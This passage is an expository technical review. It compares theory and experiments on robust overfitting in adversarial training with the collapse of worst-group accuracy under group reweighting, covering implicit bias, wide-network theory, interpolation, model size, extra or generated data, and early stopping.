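Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, studied a linear classifier that can separate its training data. They used the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, which is close to the logistic loss when the margin $m$ is large. For a linear classifier, an attack of radius $\epsilon$ lowers the margin of every example by the same amount:

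$$\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \; y\langle\theta, x+\delta\rangle \;=\; y\langle\theta, x\rangle - \epsilon\|\theta\|_*$$

The dual norm $\|\theta\|_*$ measures how far an attack can move the output. It is the Euclidean length $\|\theta\|_2$ for $\ell_2$ attacks, and the sum of the absolute values of the weights, $\|\theta\|_1$, for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Li and colleagues prove that the direction of $\theta$ converges to the robust max-margin classifier:

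$$\underset{\|\theta\|_2 = 1}{\arg\max}\; \Big(\min_i \; y_i\langle\theta, x_i\rangle - \epsilon\|\theta\|_*\Big)$$

Every candidate classifier has a Euclidean length of 1, so an $\ell_2$ attack subtracts $\epsilon$ from every margin and can't change which classifier is best. In the limit, adversarial training therefore reaches the ordinary max-margin classifier, as ERM does. An $\ell_\infty$ attack subtracts more from the margins of classifiers that spread their weight over many features, so it can change which one is best.

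For example, a training set might contain just two points, $(2,1)$ with label 1 and $(-2,-1)$ with label −1. If $\theta$ starts at zero, every ERM step moves it in the direction $(2,1)$, and reweighting the points changes only the length of the step. An $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.5 pushes each point straight toward the decision boundary. The points stay on the same line through the origin, so the direction of $\theta$ is still $(2,1)$. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 0.5 instead lowers both coordinates of the positive point by 0.5 and raises both coordinates of the negative point by 0.5. From the second step on, the classifier therefore trains on $(1.5, 0.5)$ and $(-1.5, -0.5)$, and its direction approaches $(3,1)$.

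The two directions give different answers for some new inputs. For $(1,-2.5)$, the classifier $(2,1)$ has an output of −0.5 and $(3,1)$ has an output of 0.5. They also differ in how large an attack they can withstand on the training points:

| Attack during training | Limit direction | Smallest $\ell_2$ change that reaches the boundary | Smallest $\ell_\infty$ change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
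| None, or $\ell_2$ with radius 0.5 | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 1.67 |
| $\ell_\infty$ with radius 0.5 | (3, 1) | 2.21 | 1.75 |
| $\ell_\infty$ with radius 1 | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The effect of an $\ell_\infty$ attack lasts because it grows with the classifier's parameters $\theta$. The attack subtracts $\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$ from the margin, an amount that doubles whenever $\theta$ doubles, whereas an importance weight shifts the margin by a fixed amount. The attack thus resembles the factor $\Delta_y$ in the loss of Kini and colleagues, which multiplies the margin and also changes the limit.

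These results require an attack radius small enough for some linear classifier to withstand every attack on the training data. In the example, that means a radius below 2.24 for $\ell_2$ attacks and below 2 for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Above this threshold, Li and colleagues show that the training loss can't approach zero and that adversarial training is equivalent to ERM with a penalty on the size of the classifier's weights. Even an $\ell_2$ attack then has a lasting effect, much as a strong weight penalty preserves the effect of group weights.

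### The speed of training

An $\ell_2$ attack that does not change the limit of training can still make training much faster. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) bounds the number of steps gradient descent needs to place every training point at least $\epsilon$ from the decision boundary. Let $\gamma$ be the largest such distance that any linear classifier achieves. With adversarial training at radius $\epsilon$, the number of steps is at most polynomial in $1/(\gamma-\epsilon)$, while without attacks it can be exponential in the same quantity.

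Li and colleagues also bound the distance between the current direction and the max-margin classifier. After $T$ steps, the bound is roughly proportional to $1/\log T$ for ERM and $1/\sqrt{T}$ for $\ell_2$ adversarial training, so quadrupling the number of steps halves the adversarial bound. This faster rate requires a radius just below $\gamma$, chosen according to the planned number of steps. For a general attack with a fixed radius, their bound shrinks only logarithmically.

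Adversarial training therefore gives more robustness on the training data than ERM at first, but ERM later catches up. This is closer to the part of worst-group collapse that comes from ERM improving than to robust overfitting, in which the adversarially trained network itself gets worse on new images.

### Wide networks with squared loss

*Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (Fu and Wang, 2023) has the closest result to the reweighting theorems. Fu and Wang prove that a very wide, adversarially trained network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. With squared loss and small enough perturbations, the linear model reaches the same solution whether or not it is trained on attacks. They call this degeneration and propose it as the main cause of robust overfitting.

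Their attack changes an input continuously for a fixed time $S$, in the direction that raises the loss, at a speed set by a factor $\eta_i(t)$. It has no fixed radius. For a network with one output, the prediction for any input $x$ changes during training as follows:

$$\frac{d}{dt} f_t(x) \;=\; -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Theta(x, x_i)\; e^{k_i \eta_i(t) S}\,\big(f_t(x_i) - y_i\big)$$

Here $\Theta(x, x_i)$ measures how strongly a training step on example $i$ changes the prediction for $x$, and $k_i$ is the squared length of the gradient of the output with respect to the input $x_i$. The attack appears only in the exponential factor, which is 1 without an attack and 2 when the attack doubles the error on an example.

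Each example has a positive weight, and that weight can't change where training ends. Together with the theorem of Zhai and colleagues, this shows that adversarial training in Fu and Wang's linear model is a form of reweighting, apart from the overall size of the steps. The match is close because the approximation computes the network's weight gradients at the original inputs, so the attack changes the size of an example's contribution but not its direction. In the two-point example, by contrast, the $\ell_\infty$ attack had a lasting effect because it changed the direction from $(2,1)$ to $(1.5,0.5)$.

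### Does the attack weaken as the fit improves?

In Fu and Wang's model, the adversarial objective does lose its effect at zero training loss. If the speed factor stays constant, an input moves a distance proportional to the current error, so a perfectly fitted example does not move. A fixed-radius PGD attack, however, uses only the sign of the gradient, so it can move an image to the edge of the allowed region even when the loss is tiny.

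For a model with a single linear output, suppose one attack doubles the error while a fixed-radius attack can shift the output by 0.5:

| Error before the attack | Error after the proportional attack | Error after the fixed-radius attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.51 |

Fu and Wang's model could imitate a fixed radius only if its speed factor grew without limit as the error approached zero, and their main theorem doesn't cover that case. They note that large perturbations can violate one of the theorem's conditions, and that the network then ends at a different solution from ERM.

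A fixed-radius attack can also lose its effect if the network becomes nearly flat around its training images, so that moving an image by the full radius barely changes the loss. Something like this happens late in training on CIFAR-10, where robust training accuracy can exceed 90%. But by then the network has learned to resist attacks on those images, which ERM does not train it to do.

The order of the limits is also a concern. Fu and Wang prove that the linear approximation holds for any fixed training time as the network's layers widen and the number of input values grows. They then let the linear model train forever, but the proof does not establish that a network of a given width stays close to its approximation for that long.

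In their experiments, finite networks did not degenerate completely. They trained on 12,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss and ten-step PGD for 20,000 steps, or about 213 epochs. They compared these networks with the solution that infinitely wide networks reach without attacks:

| Network | $\ell_\infty$ radius | Finite network, adversarial training | Infinitely wide network, no attacks | Infinitely wide network, Adv-NTK |
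|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 fully connected layers | 4/255 | 28.7% | 16.2% | 29.0% |
| 5 fully connected layers | 8/255 | 21.1% | 4.7% | 21.9% |
| 5 convolutional layers | 4/255 | 20.1% | 8.0% | 30.5% |
| 5 convolutional layers | 8/255 | 11.1% | 1.7% | 23.5% |

The finite networks ended with higher robust accuracy than the theoretical end point in all four cases, although 11.1% is barely better than guessing. The comparison is imperfect because the networks also differed in width and only the finite ones had a weight penalty. Still, it does not suggest that adversarial training had lost all its effect.

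The last column shows results for Adv-NTK, a method that Fu and Wang developed from their theory. It uses 2,000 held-out images under attack to directly choose how long the infinitely wide network trains on each example. This raised robust accuracy from 4.7% to 21.9% in one case, so the weights can matter a lot before training converges. But Adv-NTK did not match the best checkpoint of ordinary adversarial training. Fu and Wang suggest that finite networks gain extra robustness from nonlinear behavior, which the linear theory leaves out.

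### Squared loss with a fixed radius

Linear regression makes it possible to test whether the weakening attack is responsible for the match with reweighting. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, analyze squared loss with a fixed attack radius. The worst perturbation adds $\epsilon\|\theta\|_*$ to the absolute error on each example, so adversarial training minimizes

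$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i - \langle\theta, x_i\rangle| + \epsilon\|\theta\|_*\big)^2$$

This loss stays above zero as long as $\theta$ is not zero. Yet if the model has more parameters than examples and the radius is below a threshold, the $\theta$ that minimizes it still fits the unperturbed data exactly, and has the smallest dual norm of all solutions that do. For $\ell_2$ attacks, this is the solution with the smallest $\|\theta\|_2$, which ERM also reaches when it starts from zero. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, it is the one with the smallest $\|\theta\|_1$, which tends to have many zero weights.

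The two-point example also works with squared loss and target values of 1 and −1. Every exact fit satisfies $2\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$. ERM and training against $\ell_2$ attacks of any radius below 2.24 both lead to $(0.4, 0.2)$, while training against $\ell_\infty$ attacks of any radius between 0 and 2 leads to $(0.5, 0)$. Below these thresholds, the solution therefore depends on the shape of the attack but not on its radius. With the exponential loss, it depended on both the shape and the radius of an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

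An $\ell_2$ attack can thus become redundant, even if it never weakens, when ERM already prefers the solution that best resists it. If robust overfitting happened mainly because the adversarial objective lost its effect, one might expect robust test accuracy to fall more under $\ell_2$ attacks than under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Rice and colleagues found that it fell less under $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but more on ImageNet. These comparisons are only weak evidence because radii in different norms are not equivalent.

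### Nonlinear networks

The argument that $\ell_2$ attacks are redundant does not extend to nonlinear networks. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) studies ordinary training of two-layer ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs. When training drives the logistic or exponential loss to zero, the network approaches a solution that meets the basic conditions for maximizing the margin relative to the size of its weights. In a linear classifier, such a solution is also the most robust against $\ell_2$ attacks. For certain datasets, however, the paper proves that every two-layer ReLU network meeting these conditions is vulnerable to small perturbations, even though robust networks exist.

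Greater width doesn't solve the problem. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) also finds that ordinary training can miss robust solutions in highly overparameterized ReLU networks. Adversarial training could find a better solution in these settings, but the theorems cover only ordinary training. They don't show whether adversarial training finds such a solution or keeps it as training continues.

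### How interpolation can hurt robustness without label noise

Adversarial training could also lose robustness without ending at the same solution as ERM, if the solution that fits every training example is less robust to attack than one that leaves some error. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021) prove in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* that this happens in linear models with error-free labels.

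Their regression model has $d$ independent Gaussian features and $n$ examples, with labels equal to $\langle\theta^\star, x\rangle$, where the true weight vector $\theta^\star$ has length 1. They train it without attacks, using a penalty $\lambda\|\theta\|_2^2$. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the solution becomes the shortest $\theta$ that fits all the data. At test time, an $\ell_2$ attack of radius $\epsilon$ can move the input only at right angles to $\theta^\star$, so it never changes the correct answer.

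Part of the model's error lies along the true direction, because the model underestimates the weight there. Call the square of this parallel error $P$. The rest is weight the model has put in directions that have nothing to do with the label, and $O$ is the square of this orthogonal error. The robust risk, which is the expected squared error under attack, is then

$$R_\epsilon \;=\; P + (1+\epsilon^2)\,O + \sqrt{\frac{8\epsilon^2}{\pi}\, O\,(P+O)}$$

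Without an attack, the risk is $P + O$, so both errors count equally. The attack multiplies $O$ by $1+\epsilon^2$ and adds the square-root term, which is also zero when $O$ is zero. An attacker can therefore increase the risk only through the weight in irrelevant directions.

The formulas of Donhauser and colleagues give the following values for twice as many features as examples and a radius of 0.4:

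| Penalty $\lambda$ | Parallel error $P$ | Orthogonal error $O$ | Risk without attack | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact fit) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.766 |
| 0.2 | 0.330 | 0.188 | 0.517 | 0.746 |
| 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.143 | 0.553 | 0.756 |

Exact fitting gives the lowest ordinary risk in the table but the highest robust risk. A small penalty reduces the orthogonal error but increases the parallel error, which lowers the robust risk and raises the ordinary risk. The reduction in robust risk is small here, about 3%. A developer who tuned the penalty for ordinary risk would choose no penalty.

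The model in this calculation never trains on perturbed data, but the theorem of Ribeiro and colleagues implies that training against small $\ell_2$ attacks would give the same exact fit, and therefore the same robust risk. Their results are also a reason to be cautious about blaming interpolation in general. In one of their examples with 60 data points, adding features raised the threshold radius and made the shortest exact fit more robust to attacks in the matching norm. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, however, adding features can make the $\ell_2$-shortest fit more vulnerable.

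### Average margin and minimum margin

Donhauser and colleagues also trained linear classifiers against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, using 1,000 examples with 8,000 features, only one of which determined the label. As they reduced the weight penalty, the classifier reached 100% robust accuracy on the training data. Reducing it further substantially raised the error on new data, with and without an attack. Continuing gradient descent without a penalty had a similar effect.

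They then tested whether label noise from the attack had caused this. An unrestricted attack of radius 0.1 pushes about 8% of the training examples across the true decision boundary, which makes their original labels wrong. The classifier still overfit when they removed this noise by preventing the attack from crossing the boundary. Overfitting in this linear model therefore doesn't require label noise from the attack, which Dong and colleagues propose as a cause of robust overfitting in networks.

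Donhauser and colleagues propose that the strength of the penalty determines which margins training increases. With a strong penalty, the weights and margins stay small, and the logistic loss is then close to a straight line. Raising any example's margin by a given amount lowers the loss by about the same amount, so training increases the average margin. With a weak penalty, margins grow until the examples with the smallest margins account for most of the loss, so training increases the minimum margin.

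The true classifier uses only the relevant feature, which gives it an average margin of about 0.80. But among 1,000 examples, the smallest absolute value of this Gaussian feature is typically around 0.001, so the smallest margin is tiny. To increase it, the classifier has to put weight on irrelevant features. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can perturb all of these features at once, so spreading small weights across many of them reduces robustness. Donhauser and colleagues present this as a conjecture and support it with simulations in which estimators with weight spread over more features had higher robust error.

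One of their experiments gives more direct evidence that fitting every example is the problem. Flipping the labels of a moderate share of training examples lowered the unpenalized classifier's robust error. With enough wrong labels, the classifier could not fit all the perturbed training data, so it could no longer reach the robust max-margin solution. They don't recommend flipping labels, because a well-chosen penalty on its own always worked better.

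This account resembles Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues' explanation of worst-group error. In both, the minimum-margin objective makes a linear model use irrelevant features to accommodate difficult examples. In discussing related work, Donhauser and colleagues connect robust overfitting to research showing that overparameterized models need regularization to classify all subpopulations accurately, and they note that a theory of regularization's role was missing. But their theorems cover attacks and certain shifts in the average input, not differences between groups.

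### Interpolating noisy data

The previous results concern the solutions that training finds. In *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, Peng and Yang (2026) ask whether any method that fits noisy data exactly can be robust. They assume the labels equal a smooth function of a $d$-dimensional input plus random noise $\xi_i$, and measure the squared error after an attacker moves a new input by up to $r$.

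Without an attack, exact fitting need not slow down learning at all. Earlier work had shown that the best interpolating methods reduce their error at the same rate as the best methods of any kind. Under attack, Peng and Yang prove that every exactly interpolating method has an additional error in the worst case, of the order of

$$\int \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i:\,\|x_i - x\|\le r} \xi_i^2\Big]\,dx$$

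The integral runs over all possible inputs $x$, and the maximum is zero if no training example lies within the radius. The formula describes an attacker who can move a new input onto the nearby training example with the largest memorized noise. If 1,000 examples are spread evenly over a unit square and the radius is 0.1, about 31 of them lie within reach of a typical input. The largest noise among 31 Gaussian draws is usually around 2.3 standard deviations, so the error is large even if the fitted function is otherwise perfect.

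If the attack radius stays fixed while the number of examples $n$ grows, the attacker has more memorized noise to choose from, and this additional error can keep rising. A method can avoid the additional error by leaving large enough errors on the training data. With Gaussian noise, its predictions must miss the training labels by up to order $\sqrt{\log n}$, about the size of the largest noise in the dataset.

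Peng and Yang also ran simulations with one input between −2 and 2 and 80 training examples. The table shows the median squared error for the function $x^3 - x$:

| Method | No attack | Attack radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial regression | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, changed at each training input to come within 0.3 of its label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Exact interpolation with a different local method | 0.093 | 0.827 |

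The method in the middle row differs from the one above it only at the 80 training inputs. A new random input almost never falls exactly on one of these, so the two methods have the same error without an attack. But an attacker can move the input onto a training input, which triples the error.

This result can't be applied directly to images, because it assumes that inputs fill the whole space fairly evenly. If images filled a space of 3,072 color values this way, an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of radius 8/255 would almost never reach another training image, and the additional error would be practically zero. Peng and Yang also find that a larger number of inputs can reduce the damage. If networks memorize CIFAR-10 images in a harmful way, the effect must extend well beyond the training images, as it does in the linear models.

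### A possible common cause

These results suggest that interpolating the training data can make a solution worse in ways that increase worst-case risk but have little effect on average risk. In the regression model of Donhauser and colleagues, the harm lies in directions that only an attacker exploits. In the model of Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, it falls on minority examples, which contribute little to average error.

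Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) provide further support on the group side in *Malign Overfitting*, which studies invariance, the requirement that a classifier behave the same way across environments or groups. They prove that in a simple setting, no learning rule that interpolates the training data can satisfy invariance. They also prove that their algorithm, which avoids interpolation, succeeds in the same setting, and they test their theory on Waterbirds.

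However, interpolation does not harm worst-group accuracy in every model. Suppose a classifier works equally well for all groups, and its answers are then changed only at the training inputs, as in the middle row of the simulation. If inputs vary continuously, new examples almost never coincide with training examples, so accuracy stays the same in every group. An attacker can still move inputs to the changed points. Memorizing noise at isolated points therefore harms adversarial robustness but not worst-group accuracy, which suffers only if fitting the training data changes predictions more widely.

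A group-robust objective can still help when a network interpolates its training data. Networks trained with the power-law loss of Wang, Chatterji and colleagues fit their training data, and importance weights still improved accuracy. The particular interpolating solution that training reaches therefore matters as much as whether it interpolates. If robust overfitting and the collapse of worst-group accuracy have a common cause, it would have to be a tendency to reach solutions that fit difficult examples through irrelevant details, and only some losses and models have that tendency.

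The timing is harder to explain. In the linear classifiers of Donhauser and colleagues, robust error rose substantially once the penalty was well below the level needed for 100% robust training accuracy. But in the networks of Rice and colleagues, robust test accuracy began to fall while many perturbed training images were still misclassified, so harm from complete interpolation can't explain the start of that fall. Partial memorization might, since a network can fit some hard images long before it fits them all, but the theorems for linear and very wide models don't cover that stage of training. They also don't explain why the fall should begin so soon after a cut in the learning rate.

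## Do larger networks and more data help both?

Changing the size of the network or the training set mostly affects robust overfitting and worst-group collapse differently, although the effects should be similar if the two have the same cause. Wider networks have better robust accuracy at the end of adversarial training, but wider networks trained from scratch with group weights end with worse worst-group accuracy. Extra images can eliminate robust overfitting, whereas worst-group accuracy depends more on the balance between groups than on the total amount of data. Some of these differences may come from pretraining or from the choice of dataset.

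### Wider networks in adversarial training

Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of several widths on CIFAR-10. The width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer, so doubling it roughly quadruples the number of parameters. Their usual factor was 10, and the largest network their hardware could run had a factor of 20:

| Width factor | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise |
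|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% | 7.0 |

Doubling the width improved both checkpoints but narrowed the gap between them by only 1.2 points. Robust overfitting left a significant gap at every width tested.

As width increased, the final error fell, then rose, and then fell again beyond a width factor of about 5. This is double descent across network sizes instead of training time. In ordinary training, the rise usually occurs near the size at which a network can just fit its training data, but in adversarial training it occurred well before the networks were large enough to fit all their perturbed images. The error at the best checkpoint continued to fall as width increased.

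Longer training and greater width both make it easier for a network to fit its training data, but longer training hurt robustness at every width, while greater width eventually improved it. Rice and colleagues therefore treat double descent and robust overfitting as separate phenomena.

### Wider networks with group weights

Sagawa and colleagues (2020) weighted the groups so that each contributed equally to the training loss, then varied the size of the model. On CelebA, they trained a ten-layer residual network at widths from 1 to 96. On Waterbirds, they passed each image through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18, combined its outputs at random into as many as 10,000 new features, and trained only a linear classifier on those features.

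| Dataset | Best model | Its worst-group training error | Its worst-group test error | Worst-group test error of models with zero training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Width 1 | 12.4% | 25.6% | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as models grew on both datasets. With ERM, worst-group error was high at every size, above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds. Reweighting reduced it greatly in small models but barely in large ones, as the theorems on reweighting would predict.

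A strong weight penalty made the large reweighted models much better on the worst group, but on CelebA a small network was still the best. When Sagawa and colleagues cut the training set to groups of equal size, larger models instead had lower worst-group error on both datasets, so size is harmful only when groups are imbalanced.

The CelebA networks are the fairest comparison for Rice and colleagues' networks, because both teams trained from scratch and measured error at the end of training. Doubling the width lowered final robust error by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, but going from the narrowest network to those that fit the training data perfectly raised worst-group error by more than 34 points on CelebA. However, fitting attacked images takes a larger network than fitting ordinary ones, so the CIFAR-10 experiment may not extend as far beyond the size needed to fit the training data perfectly.

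### Larger pretrained networks

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, found that increasing network size did not hurt worst-group performance. They trained residual networks, other image classifiers and BERT models of varying depth and width until the networks had nearly fit their training data. Larger pretrained networks did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MultiNLI and about the same on CelebA. On Waterbirds, a pretrained 152-layer network had a worst-group error about 18% lower than an 18-layer one. Networks trained from scratch did not improve or get worse with size.

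These results do not contradict those of Sagawa and colleagues. Pham and colleagues used only ERM, without group weights, so larger networks could not lose the advantage that group weights give small ones. Pham and colleagues recommend group DRO when group labels are available. Their ERM networks reached 39.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with a published 84.6% for group DRO.

A later study examined pretrained networks with weights for classes, though not for groups. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared three ways to balance the classes:

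- giving examples from the smaller class more weight in the loss
- drawing them more often
- removing examples from the larger class.

The experiments used pretrained networks with 3.4 to 101 million parameters, trained for longer than usual. With suitable class balancing, larger networks generally had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among networks that fit their training data. On Waterbirds and CelebA, accuracy kept improving well beyond the size needed to fit the training data. Without balancing, or with the wrong kind, larger networks did no better or did worse. The worst results were on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions a demographic group.

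However, pretraining did not prevent collapse during training. On CelebA and CivilComments, weighting the smaller class more heavily and sampling it more often both raised worst-group accuracy early on, but the gain disappeared by the end of training. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class because its examples are sampled so often or weighted so heavily. Another explanation, based on the reweighting theorems, is that the weights stop having an effect.

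Pretraining also makes the effect of size harder to isolate, because a larger pretrained network has more parameters and has probably also learned better features. In the Waterbirds experiment of Sagawa and colleagues, the pretrained network stayed fixed, and only the number of random combinations of its outputs grew. This made examples easier to memorize without improving the underlying features, and worst-group error rose. Pretraining alone therefore does not make size harmless. The improvement that Pham and colleagues found may come from better features rather than more parameters.

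### How size could have opposite effects

A single mechanism could still produce these different results if a larger network both memorizes better and learns better features. In adversarial training, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* found far fewer robustly unlearnable images for a large Wide ResNet than for a compact network. A larger network thus has fewer images it can fit only by memorizing.

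Better features would help in the group setting too. In the earlier linear example, the penalty for memorization was $200/s$ for a model that used the spurious feature and $500/s$ for one that used the core feature. The core-feature penalty is proportional to the variance of the noise in that feature. If a better network halves the size of the noise, the variance falls to a quarter and the penalty falls to $125/s$. The max-margin solution would then rely more on the core feature, even though the groups are as imbalanced as before.

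This account is an inference from the linear model. One weakness is that its two opposing effects could explain almost any relationship between size and robustness. Comparing networks of different sizes would be a stronger test of a shared mechanism if researchers measured feature quality and memorization separately.

### Extra images in adversarial training

The effect of extra data on robust overfitting is much clearer. Rice and colleagues supplemented CIFAR-10 with 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large web collection, and labeled them with an ordinary classifier. Each training batch was half CIFAR-10 images and half new ones. The best robust error of a small residual network fell from 46.7% to 40.2%, the only substantial improvement over early stopping among the methods they tried.

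The error swung across a range of almost 10 points from epoch to epoch, even after the training error had leveled off. The final error of 47.1% looks like severe overfitting, but the error did not rise steadily to that level. The network still saw each CIFAR-10 image once per epoch, so the extra images reduced overfitting without making the original ones less frequent.

In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained a Wide ResNet with 500,000 additional images from the same collection, and robust overfitting disappeared. The learning rate still dropped two-thirds of the way through training, so that drop isn't enough to cause overfitting when there is plenty of data.

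They also measured the separate effects of data and size on robust accuracy:

| Network | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 54.4% | 63.1% | 8.6 |
| Wide ResNet-70-16 | 57.2% | 65.9% | 8.7 |
| Gain from size | 2.7 | 2.8 | |

The larger network has about seven times as many parameters as the smaller one, yet the extra images improved robustness about three times as much as the extra size did. These gains come from checkpoints chosen on validation images, with weight averaging, so they measure how robust a network can become rather than how much robustness it later loses.

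### Generated images

The extra images can be generated by a model. Rebuffi and colleagues trained three image generators on only the CIFAR-10 training set and drew a million images from each. One was a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, and the others were two older kinds of generator, BigGAN and VDVAE. Only the diffusion model's images prevented robust overfitting. Training on those images alone gave better robustness than training on the 50,000 original images.

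To find out why, they took 10,000 images from each source and looked for the most similar image in the CIFAR-10 training set, the test set or the source itself. They also tested CutMix, which replaces part of a training image with part of another:

| Source of images | Closest to a training image | Closest to a test image | Closest to another image from the source | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
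| 80 Million Tiny Images | 30.1% | 29.2% | 40.7% | 8.6 |
| Diffusion model | 21.8% | 20.2% | 58.1% | 6.3 |
| BigGAN | 11.5% | 10.5% | 78.0% | 1.6 |
| VDVAE | 6.7% | 5.8% | 87.5% | 1.1 |
| CutMix | 84.0% | 4.5% | 11.5% | 3.1 |

The gain from added images was larger when more of them resembled test images. CutMix also prevented robust overfitting, even though its images stay close to the training set. Preventing robust overfitting and reaching high robustness are therefore partly separate problems. Making training images harder to memorize may be enough to prevent the overfitting, but high robustness seems to require more varied data.

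Later work used far more generated images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, showing each image only once in nearly all cases. They modeled the test loss, which combines performance with and without an attack, as

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

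where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of images. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data, and both $B$ and $E$ depend on the quality of the images. In this formula, a larger network always lowers the loss. A similar formula for the reweighted networks of Sagawa and colleagues would need a term that grows with $N$.

Larger networks and more data work best together. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images, reached a robust accuracy of 71.6%. The previous best network used the same amount of computation and had 267 million parameters, but reached 70.7%. With more computation and 500 million images, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.7% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

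Low-quality generated images limited these gains, and networks trained on them overfit sooner. When a network sees each image only once, this overfitting is unlikely to come from memorizing repeated images. The network may instead be learning how generated images differ from real ones. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) also identifies synthetic data quality as a limit on the benefits of scale.

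In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) call training on diffusion-generated images arguably the most effective approach to robust overfitting so far. They raised robust accuracy further on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by also training the classifier's internal features to match those of the diffusion model.

However, whether more data helps depends on its content. Lee and colleagues made networks more robust by removing the hardest training images. When they waited until after 100 epochs to remove these images, test accuracy improved more in adversarial training than in ordinary training.

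### More data or more minority examples?

For group robustness, it matters which examples a larger dataset adds. Extending the 1,000-image example from the linear model of Sagawa and colleagues gives the following costs:

| Training set | Minority examples | All examples | Cost of spurious feature | Cost of core feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 1,000 | $200/s$ | $500/s$ |
| 1,000 more majority examples | 50 | 2,000 | $200/s$ | $1{,}000/s$ |
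| Ten times as many of each | 500 | 10,000 | $2{,}000/s$ | $5{,}000/s$ |
| 100 more minority examples | 150 | 1,100 | $600/s$ | $550/s$ |

With ten times as much data in the same proportions, relying on the spurious feature still requires less memorization than relying on the core feature, by the same factor. Adding 100 minority examples makes the core feature the one that requires less memorization. This calculation assumes that the model can memorize every example. If the dataset grows but the model doesn't, the model eventually can't fit every example, and group weights regain their effect.

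In their simulations, Sagawa and colleagues varied the ratio of majority to minority examples but kept the size of the training set fixed, so the results don't show the effect of adding data. When 90% of the examples came from the majority groups, a small model reached a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of large models leveled off at about 55%. When the groups were the same size, large models did better than small ones.

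On real images, balancing the training data can matter more than having more of it. Sagawa and colleagues created balanced training sets that kept less than 5% of the images in either dataset. On the worst group, large models trained on these sets roughly matched or beat the best small reweighted models trained on all the data.

Removing data can also lower worst-group accuracy, as LaBonte and colleagues found when they balanced the classes in Waterbirds by removing landbirds at random. This cut the number of landbirds on water from 184 to about 56, in proportion with the rest of their class. The same method helped on CelebA because the rare group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class and lost no examples. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, keeping some of the extra majority-class examples and sampling the smaller class more often worked better than full removal.

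Having many minority examples does not always prevent worst-group accuracy from collapsing either. The smallest group in CelebA has about 25 times as many images as the smallest in Waterbirds, yet the collapse occurred on CelebA and not on Waterbirds. The two tasks and training procedures differ in too many ways to isolate the cause.

Adversarial training differs in this respect, since 500,000 extra images eliminated robust overfitting without balancing easy and hard ones. If the added images contain about the same proportion of hard examples as CIFAR-10, the linear group model would predict little change. One possible explanation is that a detail found in only one of 50,000 images becomes a learnable pattern when similar images are added. In Waterbirds, by contrast, the network can already learn the shape of a bird, but the imbalance favors the background. Alternatively, the added images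 may have been easier than the originals, which would make them more like a balanced dataset than they appear.

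## Does early stopping work for both, and for the same reason?

Early stopping keeps a checkpoint from partway through training instead of the final network. It recovers most of the lost robustness in adversarial training and most of the lost worst-group accuracy in group DRO. The reasons are probably partly different. In adversarial training, it seems to help by limiting how much the network memorizes. In group DRO, it also ends training while the group weights still affect the network. Without such weights, stopping early can make worst-group accuracy much lower.

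### Stopping adversarial training

Rice and colleagues used 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images to choose a checkpoint. Its robust error was 46.9%, only 0.2 points above the 46.7% of the best checkpoint in the run. An error rate measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points, but this noise has little effect on the choice of checkpoint. Robust error rises by several points after its minimum, and much of the noise cancels out when comparing checkpoints because they are all tested on the same images.

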